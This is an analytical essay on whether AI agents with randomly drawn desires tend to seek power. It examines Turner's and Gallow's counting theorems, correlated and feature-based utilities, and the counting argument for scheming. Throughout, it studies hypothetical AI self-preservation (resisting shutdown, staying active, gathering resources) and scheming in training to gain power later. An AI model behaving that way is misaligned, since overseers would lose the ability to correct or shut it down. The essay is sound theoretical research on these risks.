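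McFadden describes a model between these extremes, equivalent to the mixed model of features and residuals. If the weights vary much more than the residuals, they largely determine whether the agent chooses a bicycle or the pony, and the residuals largely determine which bicycle. This model gives sensible shares for a short menu, but if the residuals are independent and unbounded, adding enough bicycles still makes the agent almost certain to choose one.

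### Ten prizes that are alike

The same calculations apply to Gallow's game Take or Wait, where an agent with independent values for ten prizes waits on the first day 90% of the time.

Now suppose the nine later prizes are alike in every respect the agent values, while the first is different. The first might be a forest and the others nine equal piles of paperclips. There are then only two values to draw, one for the forest and one for all the piles. If they are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent waits with probability 50%. The table of buses also covers the cases in between. The first prize corresponds to the car and the later ones to the nine buses. When the values of the later prizes have a correlation of 0.75 with each other, the agent waits 75% of the time.

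The result is different if the first prize is as similar to the later ones as they are to each other. Let every pair of the ten prizes have the same correlation ρ. For normal values with mean zero and variance one, we can write the value of prize i as

uᵢ = √ρ · z + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

All ten prizes share z, and each has its own eᵢ. These variables are independent and standard normal. The shared part cancels out of every comparison between prizes, so the agent still waits with probability 90% for every ρ below one, even when the prizes are nearly identical.

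Correlation does reduce how much the agent gains from having a choice. The best of ten independent standard normal values is about 1.54 on average, while a prize fixed in advance averages zero. Under equal correlation, the expected value of the best prize is

E[max(u₁, …, u₁₀)] = √(1 − ρ) × 1.54

At ρ = 0.9 this comes to 0.49 standard deviations. When the prizes are nearly identical, the agent still usually waits, but only because waiting carries no penalty and one of the later prizes is slightly better.

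We can see the difference by supposing that waiting lowers the value of every later prize by one standard deviation. This changes Gallow's model, which requires all outcomes to have the same mean and so excludes a penalty that every agent would dislike. In the second row of the table, the nine later prizes are identical in value and independent of the first.

| How the prizes' values are related | Waits if waiting is free | Waits if it costs one standard deviation | Expected value of the best prize, before any cost |
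|---|---|---|---|
| All ten independent | 90% | 66% | 1.54 |
| Later nine identical | 50% | 24% | 0.56 |
| All ten with correlation 0.9 | 90% | 8% | 0.49 |

With equal correlation, the agent almost never waits under a penalty at which an agent with independent values still favours delay. The agent with nine identical later prizes waits less often than the equal-correlation agent when there is no penalty, but three times as often when there is one, because its two kinds of prize can differ a great deal in value. How often an agent keeps its options open without a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how much it would give up to keep them. Acquiring resources or resisting shutdown would usually take effort or involve some risk, so the last two columns are more relevant to those cases than the first.

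Similarity can also make an agent more likely to wait. Suppose the ten prizes are different numbers of paperclips, and the agent either always prefers more or always prefers fewer. If the first prize is neither the largest nor the smallest, a later prize is certain to be better, so the agent waits 100% of the time, compared with 90% under independent values. The chance of waiting therefore depends on how the first prize is related to the later ones, as well as on how alike the later ones are.

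### Who decides which options are alike?

In a nested logit model, the researcher chooses the nests. *Generalized Extreme Value Models*, a set of econometrics slides, gives the example of Boston commuters who can drive alone, carpool, or take a bus or train. One natural grouping puts driving alone and carpooling together as private cars, and the bus and train together as public transport. The slides ask students whether they can justify other groupings and call choosing nests "more an art than a science". A commuter who cares mainly about traffic jams might group the bus with the cars and leave the train on its own.

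The data can help choose between proposed groupings, but some patterns of similarity don't fit into separate groups. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe a traveller who is equally likely to favour either of two destinations and doesn't care about the airline. Airline R flies to both destinations, S only to the first and T only to the second. The traveller chooses R three-quarters of the time when the alternative is S or T alone, and half the time when all three are available. R overlaps with both S and T, although S and T have nothing in common.

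Gul and colleagues model this with an "attribute rule". The chooser first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its weight, and then picks among the options that have it. Here the attributes are the two destinations, with equal weights. If only R and S are available, the traveller picks the second destination half the time and must then fly with R. The other half of the time, R and S are equally good, so the traveller is equally likely to pick either. R's overall probability is therefore three-quarters.

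They also give a test for likeness that doesn't depend on the options' physical properties. Two sets of options are duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else. By this test, S and T together are a duplicate of R, though neither is on its own. Which options count as duplicates depends on the chooser. For example, red and blue buses are duplicates for people who ignore colour but not for people who care about it.

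Thorstad's reply for the defender can also be stated in terms of duplicates. A single shutdown state and the whole of Dreamland are duplicates if swapping one for the other doesn't change how often agents enter each room. Gul and colleagues apply this test to one person who chooses randomly, whereas here each agent's desires are fixed but the observer doesn't know what they are. McFadden notes that the two cases are formally equivalent, because a person who draws a new utility function for each choice produces the same probabilities as a population whose members have different but fixed utility functions.

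The test requires evidence about choices, which an observer may not have for a system that nobody has built yet. The observer then needs probabilities for what such a system would treat as alike. In the simplified version of Dreamland, suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent values all 97 states equally and a 10% chance that it values each independently. The probability that it enters is

0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 97% = 32%

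This is well below the 97% that counting states would give, but above the 25% for a single shutdown state.

Whether the 97 states are alike to an agent depends on what it wants, even if a designer describes them as harmless or interchangeable. An agent that wants as many sheep as possible may care a great deal about which state it is in, while an agent that cares only about forests may treat all of them as a single option.

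## Do desires over features make seeking power more likely or less?

Giving an agent random desires over features can make it more or less likely to seek power, depending on which outcomes have similar features. In the Dreamland example, an agent that valued all the sheep-counting states equally was less likely to retire there. If an agent instead placed equal value on everything it could do while active, staying active would lose its advantage. It also matters whether the agent's weights on the features are positive or negative, because an agent that wants less of everything may have no use for resources.

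### Goals that depend on shapes or positions

Turner and colleagues' theorems count ways to reassign rewards to states. Turner later pointed out that most of these reassignments are unrealistic. Designers usually reward an agent for properties they can observe, such as a touchdown or a solved puzzle, and nobody could specify a separate reward for each of a trillion states. He therefore asked what happens when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

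In his first example, an agent starts in the middle of a small grid. If it goes left, it can settle on a blank square or a triangle. If it goes right, it can settle on a blank square, a circle or a star. The agent is patient, so only where it settles matters.

Suppose first that each of these five places has its own reward. The right side contains a copy of the left side plus one more place, so by the theorem, going right is at least as good as going left under at least half of the reassignments. Half is only a lower bound. If the five rewards are all different, the best place is on the right in exactly 3/5 of the reassignments.

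Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape. The weights for the triangle, circle and star are w₁, w₂ and w₃, and a blank square is worth zero. The best available rewards are

Left: max(0, w₁)  Right: max(0, w₂, w₃)

If at least one weight is positive and the weights are all different, the highest weight falls on the triangle in a third of the rearrangements, and the agent goes left. In the other two-thirds it goes right. If no weight is positive, the two sides tie, because both offer a blank square. The guaranteed share for the right side therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

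The agent's behaviour changes less than the guarantee does. If the three weights are independent and symmetric about zero, they are all negative with probability 1/8. An agent that tosses a coin when they are all negative goes right about 65% of the time, compared with 60% when each place has its own independent reward. The percentage rises because blank squares are now worth the same on both sides, so the choice depends on the shapes, and there are two on the right and one on the left.

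In Turner's second example, the features are the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates, with weights w₁ and w₂. Going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right lets the agent reach (1, 0). Swapping the weights turns any goal that favours going up into one that favours going right, so at least half of the orderings of the weights favour going right or leave a tie. If going right also lets the agent continue to (2, 1), it goes up only when w₁ is negative and w₂ is greater than w₁. With independent normal weights of equal variance, the agent goes up 37.5% of the time and right 62.5% of the time.

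The guarantee disappears in his third example. Going left now leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). If both weights are −1, the agent goes left, and swapping two equal weights changes nothing. Comparing the best place on each side gives a simple rule:

The agent goes right if 2w₁ + w₂ > 0, and left if 2w₁ + w₂ < 0.

An agent with two positive weights always goes right, and one with two negative weights always goes left. If the distribution of weights is sign-symmetric and ties have probability zero, each side is best half the time. Both sides offer two places to settle, but one side can be turned into the other only by reversing the signs, not by relabelling the features.

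Features can also remove a strong tendency. Turner mentions a reward that depends only on whether the agent is dead or alive. Among goals that give every state its own reward, those that favour survival might outnumber those that favour death by 1,000 to 1. When the reward depends only on those two features, the ratio falls to 1 to 1, because the agent values every way of being alive equally.

### Which goals count as plausible?

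The counting argument works for a restricted set of goals if the set is closed under the relevant swaps. That is, whenever a plausible goal makes the agent choose the smaller set of outcomes, each swap used in the argument must turn that goal into another plausible goal that makes the agent choose the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem includes this requirement.

Swapping features is often a natural way to meet the condition. In the shape example, we can replace the triangle with the circle and then list the circle's features, or we can list the triangle's features and then swap the entries for triangle and circle. Both give the same list. When this holds for all the relevant states, a symmetry in the environment carries over to goals that depend on features. This would fail if, for example, designers would reward an agent for reaching triangles but never for reaching circles.

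Turner and Tadepalli apply the argument to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects items in a temple. They suppose the reward is a weighted count of the items the player holds at the end, with weights that are positive and all different. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. An agent that explores three more rooms can also finish with a sword, or with both. If the agent stays in the first room, it must weight the key more than the sword, so swapping the two weights makes it leave to get the sword. The swapped weights are still positive, so the set of plausible goals is closed under such swaps.

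How likely the agent is to leave the room depends heavily on the assumption that weights are positive. Every inventory that requires leaving includes the sword, so an agent that can obtain any of the four inventories leaves exactly when its weight on the sword is positive. If all the weights are positive, it always leaves, but if the sword's weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, it leaves only half the time.

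Closure also doesn't determine how probable each plausible goal is. Readers of Turner's work asked what would happen if simpler goals were more probable. In one common scheme, every extra bit in a goal's shortest description halves its probability. Suppose n swaps turn a goal that avoids power into n goals that seek it. One way to describe a swapped goal is to add k bits to the original's description for the rule that generates the swaps, and log₂ n bits to pick one of them. This guarantees only that each swapped goal has at least 1/(n × 2ᵏ) of the original's probability, and that all n together have at least 1/2ᵏ of it.

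The rule may have to represent the whole environment, which would make k large. A commenter who had expected the theorems to carry over to simplicity-weighted goals withdrew the argument for this reason. Power-seeking goals could still be more probable, since the swapped goals might have shorter descriptions of their own, but counting swaps doesn't establish that.

### Agents that want more and agents that want less

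Turner uses two video games as thought experiments about the signs of the weights. He reasons about what training would produce but reports no training runs.

The first is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. The reward is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end, and the opponent's strategy is fixed. If every weight is zero, the agent learns nothing and soon loses. If every weight is negative, it learns to throw away its resources and gather no more, and losing the game after that doesn't affect its reward. If any weight is positive, it learns to gather as much of that resource as possible, which requires staying in the game.

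In the second example, the agent plays Minecraft, a game of mining and building. The reward puts one weight on the amount of iron ore and another on the amount of coal in chests near the starting point after two days of game time. Turner expects a sufficiently capable learner to stay alive if either weight is positive. If both are negative, the learner has no reason to hoard either resource and receives little useful feedback.

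One positive weight is enough in these cases because the agent can ignore whatever it doesn't want. Suppose an agent can raise the amount of each of m resources from zero to anything up to c, and a more powerful agent has a higher c. The best utility it can achieve is

c · [max(w₁, 0) + max(w₂, 0) + … + max(wₘ, 0)]

The agent leaves resources with negative weights at zero, so it benefits from a higher c as long as at least one weight is positive. If the weights are independent and symmetric about zero, 75% of agents benefit when there are two resources, and 99.9% when there are ten. Agents can therefore have a strong tendency to seek power even when their weights are symmetric about zero.

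Some agents with negative weights also need power. Discussing the StarCraft case, a reader pointed out that an agent that starts with a huge stock of resources might have to build infrastructure to spend it quickly, or cripple an opponent who could interfere. Turner replied that his conclusion was about the actual game, where players start with few resources, and agreed that other games could create different incentives. Another commenter described a chess variant in which each player tries to force the other to deliver checkmate. Its opening stages resemble ordinary chess, because a player needs a dominant position to force the opponent to do anything.

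If power lets an agent change each quantity by up to c in either direction, the best gain is

c · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

Every agent with a nonzero weight then benefits from a higher c. The table compares three kinds of choice for agents with two independent weights symmetric about zero, assuming that agents give up nothing to gain power.

| What the first option offers compared with the second | Agents that prefer the first option |
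|---|---|
| Larger changes in either direction | 100% |
| Larger increases, with no decreases possible under either option | 75% |
| Increases, where the second option offers matching decreases | 50% |

The weights are drawn the same way in all three rows, so the differences come from what power makes possible. Knowing the signs of the weights would change the predictions only in the lower two rows.

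### Goals about actions, observations or states

Turner also compares agents whose goals depend on different parts of their history. An action-observation history records everything an agent does and sees, while an observation history leaves out the actions.

In one example, an agent first chooses whether to switch itself off and then presses a left or right button. If it is off, pressing the button has no effect.

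| First action | Second action | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Left | Blank screen |
| Switch off | Right | Blank screen |
| Stay on | Left | Red screen |
| Stay on | Right | Green screen |

If the agent assigns a separate value to each action-observation history, switching off and staying on lead to two histories each, so an exchangeable draw makes them equally likely to be better. If the agent ignores its actions, the two switch-off histories (the top two rows) become a single outcome. Staying on then leads to two of the three outcomes, so an exchangeable draw over those outcomes gives it a 2/3 chance of being better.

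The difference grows with more button presses. Ten presses can produce 1,024 sequences of red and green screens, while an agent that is off sees only blank screens. But if the agent cares only about the last screen, the number of presses doesn't matter.

| What the agent's goal depends on | Stays on, one later press | Stays on, ten later presses |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 50% | 50% |
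| Observations | 67% | 99.9% |
| The last observation only | 67% | 67% |

In Turner's example, an agent looks at an image of four black or white pixels and flips one pixel in each of 50 steps. Flipping one particular pixel first kills the agent, and its later actions then have no effect. That action leads to a single observation history, while any other first action leaves 4⁴⁹ (about 3 × 10²⁹) open. If only the final image matters and the agent also observes whether it is alive, there are 16 final states in which it survives and one in which it doesn't, so at least 16/17 (about 94%) of the reassignments favour survival. Turner describes instrumental convergence as nonexistent for goals over action-observation histories, strong for goals over observation histories and moderate for goals over states.

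Ignoring actions is a choice of features, because histories that look the same must then have the same value. In the ten-press example, ignoring actions reduces the 1,024 ways of being off to one but leaves the 1,024 ways of being on distinct. Caring only about the last screen reduces the ways of being on to two. A tendency to stay on can therefore strengthen and then weaken as the agent ignores more details.

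The even split for action-observation histories also depends on the assumption that an agent continues to "act" after it is off. In Gallow's Take or Wait, taking a prize leaves the agent no further choices, so waiting keeps its advantage even if the outcomes record everything the agent did.

A reader objected that we can add a complete log of the agent's actions to almost any environment. The reader argued that convergence then disappears if the agent has a separate value for every state of the world, including the log, even though such a small addition should hardly affect how a real agent behaves. Turner accepted this conclusion for values drawn separately for each state, but replied that the goals we would give an agent have more structure. He added that the log must record the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed, which an ordinary security camera could not do. If the features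 the agent values don't include the log, adding it doesn't change the agent's preferences.

Another reader noted that some goals over action-observation histories ignore the actions, and that these goals favour staying on. Each such goal must give many histories exactly the same value, which has probability zero if the values are independent and continuously distributed.

A computer chess experiment by Beal and Smith illustrates how independent values can favour keeping options open. A chess program normally looks several moves ahead and evaluates the positions it could reach. When their program gave those positions random values, it still played better the further ahead it looked. A move that leaves more continuations is more likely to lead to a position with an extreme random value, so the program tended to keep its pieces mobile, which is useful in chess. The program's values were independent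 for positions, but not for the moves that led to them.

Turner and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated what we can learn about real agents from goals over whole histories. Ngo argued that a simple agent that often acts at random can require a very complicated utility function, because any simple one would eventually fail to match its actions. Many complicated utility functions therefore describe agents with no interest in power. Turner also suspected that utility functions drawn uniformly over histories of the universe might not produce convergence. But he argued that reward functions usually have more structure. Rewards add up over time and depend on what the agent observes, so an agent can often repeat whatever earns reward, as long as it keeps running.

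Ngo replied that this reasoning applied to an agent that could already make long-term plans, whereas a newly initialised neural network might settle into mediocre behaviour without acquiring goals. He also doubted that optimal behaviour was a useful model of real agents. An optimal human would presumably be born with vast amounts of knowledge, so imagining one doesn't help predict what people do. Turner first defended optimal agents as a simplified starting point, but later wrote that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that use an internal utility function to choose between plans.

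### Smooth desires and better technology

Jeremy Gillen, who suggested a Gaussian process in the discussion of Gallow's draft, gave an example in which 1,000 numbers describe the world at each of a million time steps. The random utility function gives a value to the whole trajectory. The agent can make small edits to the numbers, or first improve its intelligence, technology or resources to gain more control over later edits. Gillen expected the vast majority of random agents to make these improvements early.

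In a Gaussian process, the values at different points are jointly normal, and a covariance function determines how closely any two of them move together. One common choice is

Cov(u(x), u(y)) = σ² · exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between x and y, and ℓ is a length scale. Points a tenth of a length scale apart have a correlation of 0.995. At one length scale this falls to 0.61, and at three it is about 0.01. The draw can therefore make nearby worlds almost equally desirable while leaving distant ones nearly independent.

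In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Gallow answered that he had set out to prove things about every decision an agent might face, not about one particular model. He also said that technology has two opposing effects, since it gives an agent more plans but makes plans less predictable. Gillen removed these effects by supposing that technology only increases the size of each edit from 0.01 to 0.1.

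To separate the effect of the draw from that of the environment, suppose that only one edit remains and the agent cares only about the result. If a single number describes the world, the agent can raise or lower it by 0.01 without the technology, or by 0.1 with it. If 1,000 numbers describe the world, the agent can raise or lower any one of them, so it has 2,000 possible edits with or without the technology. The table gives the probability that the best large edit is better than the best small one.

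| Length scale of the agent's desires | One number | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter than 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| Much longer than 0.01 but much shorter than 0.1 | 67% | 99.95% |
| Much longer than 0.1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With a very short length scale, all the results have independent values, so technology gives no advantage. In the middle row, the small edits all lead to nearly the same value, while each large edit leads to an independent one. The single-number agent then compares two new values with one old value, while the other agent compares 2,000 new values with one old value. With a very long length scale, utility is close to a straight line over these distances, so the agent wants to move as far as possible in its preferred direction, and a large edit takes it ten times further than a small one.

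The environment determines how far the agent can reach, and that distance matters because the draw is smooth. If technology gave the agent access to a different region of the same size and shape, smoothness would not favour technology. If technology allowed edits of any size up to 0.1, the agent could still make all the small edits, so technology would be at least as good under any draw over final results. This is Tarsney's inclusion result, and it holds without smoothness, whereas Gillen's example needs smoothness because technology replaces small edits with large ones.

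Smoothness also limits how much the agent can care about the means it uses. Improving technology takes up one step in a million, so a smooth utility function gives it little weight compared with the changes it makes possible. If the agent could have strong feelings about technology itself, the tendency would be weaker. Suppose its gain from better results is g|s| and its liking for the technology is t, where s and t are independent standard normal variables. It then chooses the technology if t + g|s| > 0, so

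Probability of choosing technology = 1/2 + arctan(g) / 180°

with arctan(g) in degrees. This is 53% if g is 0.1, 75% if g is 1 and 97% if g is 10. Under independent values for whole trajectories, nothing keeps the agent's attitude to a single step small.

A smooth draw also weakens both of the effects Gallow mentioned. Extra plans add less if they lead to similar results, and unpredictability matters less if a plan's possible results are alike. For example, the expected utility of an act with 100 equally likely outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.1σ if the outcomes' values are independent, but 0.95σ if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Which effect is larger therefore depends on how many plans there are, how uncertain each one is, and how similar their results are.

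### Rewards and the goals that agents learn

In 2023 Turner added a warning to his analysis of feature-based rewards. He still thought the narrow technical claims in the analysis were correct, but he called it practically irrelevant to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) because it treated reward functions as if they were an agent's goals. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted that a capable reinforcement learning algorithm need not produce an agent that tries to maximise its reward.

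In many training methods, reward makes the network more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. Turner imagines an operator who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The reward might strengthen the robot's tendency to recognise trash and pick it up without making it care about the button. He concedes that a system that learned about rewards from text before such training might come to pursue reward directly, and regards this as an empirical question.

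Turner and Tadepalli's counting results can still apply if we read the weights as settings of the training process and count how many settings lead to each kind of behaviour. But to draw an agent's *desires* over features, we need the features and weights that the agent itself has acquired. For example, a designer who rewards an agent for iron ore knows that the reward function gives ore a positive weight. The trained agent might want ore, but it might instead want to dig or fill chests, or it might have only habits that used to earn points.

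## Can ignorance of an agent's desires tell us which draw to use?

The principle of indifference isn't enough to justify drawing an agent's values independently, even for an observer who doesn't know which features the agent cares about. Under this principle, someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them equal probabilities. Gallow's argument for independence resembles an application of the principle.

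### From ignorance to independence

Gallow reaches his draw in four steps:

1. From the fact that an agent is intelligent, we can infer nothing about what it wants.
2. If nobody designs its desires, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires.
3. The probabilities for this sample should not favour some kinds of desire over others.
4. The values of all outcomes should therefore have the same mean, be symmetric about it, and be independent of one another.

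The second step already goes beyond the first. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how probable each one is. A bent coin, for example, can land either way but may land heads far more often than tails.

The fourth step has a larger gap. Ruling out a bias towards gold constrains the values of single outcomes, but independence concerns how the values of different outcomes are related. Suppose every outcome is either good for the agent (+1) or bad (−1). We pick a percentage at random between 0 and 100, then make each outcome good with that probability. Every outcome is good with probability one half, the values are exchangeable, and swapping good and bad throughout leaves the probabilities unchanged. But once we learn that one outcome is good, the probability that another is good rises to 2/3, because a good outcome is evidence that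 the percentage is high. Adding a tiny random amount to each value would make the distributions continuous, as Gallow requires, without removing the correlation.

This draw could be called biased towards agents that like nearly everything or nearly nothing, but independence is also biased. If separate coin tosses decide whether each of 1,000 outcomes is good or bad, the probability that between 450 and 550 are good is over 99.8%. An observer who assumes independence is therefore almost certain that the agent likes about half of all outcomes, which is a strong belief to hold about an agent whose desires are supposedly unknown. If we instead pick the percentage of good outcomes at random, every number from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely.

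When critics questioned his distribution, Gallow said he was trying to read the instrumental convergence thesis charitably, in light of the orthogonality thesis. On this view, he is working out what follows from his opponents' own starting point. If ignorance doesn't support independence, we learn less about real agents from his results. But then those who defend instrumental convergence by arguing from ignorance also have no distribution to derive it from.

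### Even-handed about what?

In the example with five combinations of paperclips and forest, the unchanged world was best with probability 1/5 when we treated the outcomes even-handedly, but never when we treated the two weights even-handedly. Neither draw favours paperclips over forest. Their results differ because the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on how we divide up the possibilities. This is called the partition problem.

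*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. The post compares choosing a method to choosing a map projection, such as Mercator, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

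If we draw desires over features instead of outcomes, we still have to choose the features and their units, so the problem remains. Suppose an agent's weights on paperclips and forest are independent normal variables with equal variance, and one outcome has one more unit of each than another. The agent's preference between these outcomes agrees with its attitude to forest 75% of the time. If we now measure forest in units a hundred times smaller, the same outcomes differ by one unit of paperclips and 100 of forest. If the new weights also have equal variance, the agreement rises to 99.7%. Only the unit has changed, and ignorance of the agent's desires gives us no reason to prefer one unit to the other.

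### Carnap's two measures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same choice in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he tried to base inductive reasoning on logic. In the simplest case, there are two individuals and one property that each may have or lack. A state description specifies which individuals have the property, so there are four. A structure description specifies only how many have it, so there are three. We can give each state description equal probability, or we can give each structure description equal probability and divide it equally among the state descriptions that fit it.

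| First individual | Second individual | Equal weight on states | Equal weight on structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | Has the property | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Has the property | Lacks it | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Lacks it | Has the property | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Lacks it | Lacks it | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Suppose we find that the first individual has the property. Only the first two rows remain possible, so the probability that the second also has it is

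Equal weight on states: (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2

Equal weight on structures: (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

The gap widens with more individuals. After ten positive instances and no negative ones, the probability that the next individual has the property is still 1/2 on the first measure, but 11/12 on the second. Carnap preferred the second because the first makes it impossible to learn from experience.

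If the individuals are outcomes and the property is being good for the agent, the first measure is an outcome-based draw, and the second is the draw with a random percentage. Both are exchangeable, so ignorance about particular outcomes cannot decide between them. Carnap later described a whole range of measures. If s of the n individuals examined so far have the property, the probability that the next one has it is

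(s + λ/2) / (n + λ)

Setting λ to 2 gives equal weight to each structure, and as λ grows the formula approaches equal weight for each state. The right λ depends on how uniform we expect the individuals to be, and that expectation is a substantive opinion about them.

### What an observer can learn from choices

Carnap's second measure allows an observer to learn from the outcomes already examined. Each one found to be good makes every unexamined outcome more likely to be good, and by the same amount. The observer therefore still cannot tell which of two unexamined outcomes the agent prefers.

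Under any exchangeable draw, we can't learn whether an agent prefers a to b from its choices among other outcomes. Swapping the values of a and b doesn't affect those choices, and because the draw is exchangeable, it doesn't affect the probabilities either. So for every utility function that fits the observed choices and ranks a above b, an equally likely one fits them and ranks b above a. If ties have probability zero, the agent prefers a to b with probability one half, however many such choices we observe.

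The observer can still learn about outcomes that the agent has already faced. If the agent chose a over b, a new outcome c is equally likely to rank first, second or third among the three, so the agent prefers c to b with probability 2/3 and c to a with probability 1/3. If the agent has chosen a over nine other outcomes, it prefers a new outcome to a with probability 1/11.

Under a feature-based draw, choices can also tell us about fresh outcomes. Let d be the difference in features between the outcome the agent chose and the one it rejected, and let d′ be the difference between two new outcomes. If the weights are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, then

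Probability of preferring the first new outcome = 1 − θ/180°

where θ is the angle between d and d′. Suppose the agent has chosen a world with more paperclips over one with the same amount of forest and fewer paperclips. The table shows what this implies about two worlds it has never faced.

| How the first new world differs from the second | Angle | Feature-based draw | Any exchangeable draw |
|---|---|---|---|
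| One more unit of paperclips | 0° | 100% | 50% |
| One more unit of each | 45° | 75% | 50% |
| One more of paperclips, two fewer of forest | 63° | 65% | 50% |
| One more unit of forest | 90° | 50% | 50% |

The angle rule also covers independent normal values if we give each outcome a feature that no other outcome has. When two pairs share no outcome, the difference within one pair is then always at right angles to the difference within the other, which gives one half again. The difference between c and b is at 60° to the difference between a and b, which gives the 2/3 above.

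This choice of draw arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir start with a probability distribution over rewards and update it on the agent's actions. For an observer with no other information, they suggest drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The program can then learn that a state the agent passed by was probably not worth the detour, but it can't learn which of two states is better if neither could have affected the observed behaviour. They also consider a prior that relates the rewards of neighbouring states. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun make the reward a smooth function of features and estimate from the agent's behaviour how much each feature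 matters, so what the program learns also applies to states the agent never encountered. Predicting an agent's behaviour in new situations from its past choices relies on an assumption of this kind.

### Searching without structure

The no-free-lunch theorems describe the same limitation in computer search. Suppose a program searches for the highest value of an unknown function by checking one point at a time. The original theorem shows that if every function on a finite set of points is equally likely, all search methods that never check a point twice do equally well on average. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch theorem for non-uniform distributions of target functions*, show that the result holds exactly when rearranging a function's values among the points never changes the function's probability, which is exchangeability with points in place of outcomes.

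The theorem applies to an observer who asks an agent to score outcomes one at a time to find its favourite among 1,000. Under an exchangeable draw without ties, the observer needs 500.5 questions on average to reach the favourite, however cleverly they use the earlier answers. If the agent's utility is a weighted sum of two known features, the observer can work out both weights from two well-chosen questions and then calculate the favourite.

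Search programs are useful because real problems seldom fit the theorem's condition. *Counting Arguments and AI*, a blog post, points out that the problems people want to solve tend to resemble one another, so techniques that work on one often work on others. It criticises a 2024 paper by van Rooij and co-authors that claims to prove human-like intelligence cannot feasibly be learned from data. The paper's argument relies partly on the number of possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation, about 10²⁷⁰. A reader of Gallow's draft suspected that some arguments for AI catastrophe make a similar mistake by ignoring structure.

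The analogy shows only that exchangeability is a strong assumption about a function, and a poor way to describe having no opinion about it. Success in ordinary search shows that the functions people care about have structure, but an artificial agent's utility function might not.

### The challenge to name a better distribution

Two of Gallow's readers, including Gillen, suggested replacing independent values with a Gaussian process. This formally meets Gallow's challenge, but the critic must still say which worlds count as similar and how quickly the similarity fades. In Gillen's example, the advantage of better technology depended heavily on that rate.

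Some distributions meet Gallow's conditions even if the worlds and desires are unlimited, though another reader doubted this. Gallow assumes finitely many worlds, but even with infinitely many, we can give each one a value drawn independently from a normal distribution. The conditions would be impossible to meet only if he also required every real number to be equally likely as a value, which he does not.

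One reader of Gallow's draft objected more radically that talk of "most goals" is arbitrary at best and perhaps incoherent. The reader held that the only non-arbitrary probabilities over goals are those that the actual training procedure produces. Belrose, who worked on interpreting neural networks at the research group EleutherAI, raised a similar objection in another debate, asking how anyone had established a measure on the space of possible minds that wasn't totally arbitrary.

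The training procedure does determine how often various goals would result, just as the shape of a loaded die determines how often each face comes up. But someone betting on the die without having seen it thrown still needs probabilities, and so does someone trying to predict an AI system before it is trained. Under the reader's proposal, the observer should instead assign those probabilities to what training might produce, and average over the possibilities.

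This averaging gives a further reason to doubt independence. If we are unsure whether training produces agents that like most outcomes or agents that like few, then learning that an agent likes one outcome is evidence about its training, and so about its other desires. Uncertainty about the training procedure would usually correlate an agent's values even if they were independent given the procedure.

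### Counting arguments about AI goals

The best-known dispute over such reasoning concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a "counting argument" for expecting scheming. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, while a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

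Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument about arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems. There are astronomically many ways to answer the rest, and nearly all are wrong on almost every problem. By the same reasoning, the network should have memorised its 992 answers and failed on the others, but such networks do learn to add.

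Giving every possible table of answers the same probability is equivalent to drawing each answer independently. After the 992 training examples, each unseen answer would still have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right, just as Carnap's first measure still gave a probability of one half after ten positive instances. The networks' success shows that this is the wrong way to assign probabilities to what they learn about arithmetic, but it does not directly show how they come to value outcomes.

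Networks can learn bad tables, so an inability to learn them doesn't explain the success. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on problems outside the training set. These networks scored nearly perfectly in training but did no better than chance on new problems. Ordinary training avoids such networks even though many of them lie close to the good ones.

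Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid in general. They also discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies the principle only to quantities that explain the others. If an agent calculates the value of each outcome from weights on features, the weights explain the values, so Huemer's version would support an even-handed draw over weights. Belrose and Pope would reject that too, because they think a system first learns various habits and its "goals" are a way of summarising them. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

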